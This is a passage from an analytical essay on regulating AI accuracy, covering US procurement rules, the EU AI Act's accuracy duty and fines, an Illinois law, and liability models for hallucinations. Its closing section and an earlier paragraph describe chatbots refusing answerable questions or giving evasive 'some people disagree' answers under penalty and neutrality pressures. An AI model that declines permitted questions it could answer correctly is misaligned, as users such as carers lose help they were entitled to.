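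The United States has started to use contracts in this way, though with a different emphasis. According to Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, Office of Management and Budget memo M-26-04 requires federal agencies to ensure that the AI they use is truth-seeking, accurate and ideologically neutral. The July 2025 executive order behind it calls for contracts that make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke these terms. That could make *R* large for a company with many federal customers.

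Forum AI, which sells evaluations, argues that the rule achieves little if agencies accept vendors' own test results. It is right that a requirement without a test leaves *d* close to zero. Requiring both accuracy and neutrality could also distort answers. A developer that fears a complaint about bias may have its model say "some people disagree" when a question has a clear factual answer.

A government's scrutiny of a model, like that of other attentive buyers, protects the public only if the public gets the same model. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence, but acknowledge that some developers don't sell to governments.

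### Accuracy as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level in the instructions. The act doesn't set a percentage. A developer that breaks the accuracy requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states then backed December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

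A regulator can enforce the duty even if buyers aren't attentive, but the duty covers only particular uses. A system that a public authority uses to decide who gets a benefit counts as high-risk, whereas a general chatbot that explains the same benefit to a carer normally doesn't. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their products as general-purpose and to advise people not to rely on them for important decisions.

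The size of the fine also matters. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million. The Illinois law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that could save $20 million by breaking the Illinois law would still gain after paying a $3 million fine, even if the state was certain to catch it, though the publicity might deter it more than the fine.

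### Liability for wrong answers

Courts can also make a developer compensate people harmed by its errors. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse whether liability should fall on the developer or on a professional who uses the AI, such as a doctor. In their model, the developer chooses how much to invest in accuracy, and nobody else can see the amount. The doctor can check a recommendation before acting on it, but checks don't catch every error. Harm to a patient also damages the doctor's reputation.

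A simplified example shows the conflict. Suppose 10% of an AI's recommendations are hallucinations, and half of those that a doctor follows cause the patient a loss of 20 and the doctor a loss of reputation worth 2. Checking a recommendation takes effort worth 0.5 to the doctor and catches 80% of hallucinations. If the doctor has to compensate the patient, each check prevents an expected loss to the doctor of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 22 = 0.88, which is more than the effort, so the doctor checks. If the developer has to compensate the patient instead, each check saves the doctor only 0.08, which is less than the effort, so the doctor stops checking.

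But if the doctor pays for errors, the developer in this model has no reason to improve accuracy, because nobody can see how much it invests and only liability would make it pay for them. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that professionals should be liable only when their checking is essential, and that it is better to make the developer liable once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking.

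Suppose a better model halves the hallucination rate in the example to 5%. A check now prevents a loss of only 0.44, so even a liable doctor stops checking. The share of recommendations that are hallucinations the doctor misses rises from 2% to 5%. With these numbers the doctor is right to stop, because the burden of a check exceeds the loss it prevents. However, De Chiara and colleagues also find cases in which better technology ends checking that would still have been worthwhile. In other cases, the developer invests less when professionals become better at spotting errors.

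Making developers liable can also reduce the use of AI. A doctor who doesn't have to pay damages knows he will be tempted not to check the AI's output. If a bad outcome would still hurt his reputation, he may prefer not to use the AI at all.

The model concerns professionals whose mistakes harm someone else. A carer who relies on a wrong answer is both the user and the victim, so they already have every reason to check, but they don't know that checking might be worthwhile. Making the developer liable would therefore reduce carers' checking less than it reduces doctors', and it would matter more whether carers ever made claims.

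Suppose that each of the five thousand carers lost £1,000 and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering the error. If only those who discovered it were compensated, the developer would pay about £5,000. If a single discovery led to compensation for everyone who had received the same answer, the developer would almost certainly pay £5 million, because at least one carer would almost certainly discover the error. The developer's records could identify many of the others. Collective claims would therefore give the developer a large expected loss from a widespread error, even if most users checked nothing.

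Current law is some way from this. De Chiara and colleagues note that the European Union has extended strict liability to AI products, so victims needn't prove negligence, but has withdrawn a broader proposal on AI liability. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so a missed benefit wouldn't qualify. In the United States, it is unclear whether the law that shields websites from liability for other people's content also protects AI developers.

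### When penalties lead to refusals

A developer that has to pay for wrong answers but not for unhelpful ones may simply answer fewer questions. As with benchmark penalties, the higher the penalty, the more confident a chatbot must be for answering to be worthwhile. If a right answer earns the developer 1, a penalty of 3 for a wrong one sets the confidence threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 19 sets it at 95%.

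Suppose a chatbot is 99% sure of its answers to 60 out of 100 questions, 85% sure of 30 and 40% sure of the other 10. With the lower penalty, it answers 90 questions and gets about 85 right and 5 wrong. With the higher penalty, it answers only 60 and gets nearly all of them right. Users avoid four or five wrong answers but lose about 25 correct ones. That trade is good for someone asking about a drug dose if a pharmacist is available, but bad for a carer who has nobody else to ask and could have confirmed the answer on gov.uk.

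Fines and contract terms based only on the number of false statements can have the same effect. A regulator or government buyer can reduce the problem by also requiring the chatbot to answer a minimum share of questions correctly. In the example, a minimum of 80% would rule out the cautious strategy, and the developer could meet both requirements only by making the chatbot more accurate on the questions it was unsure about.
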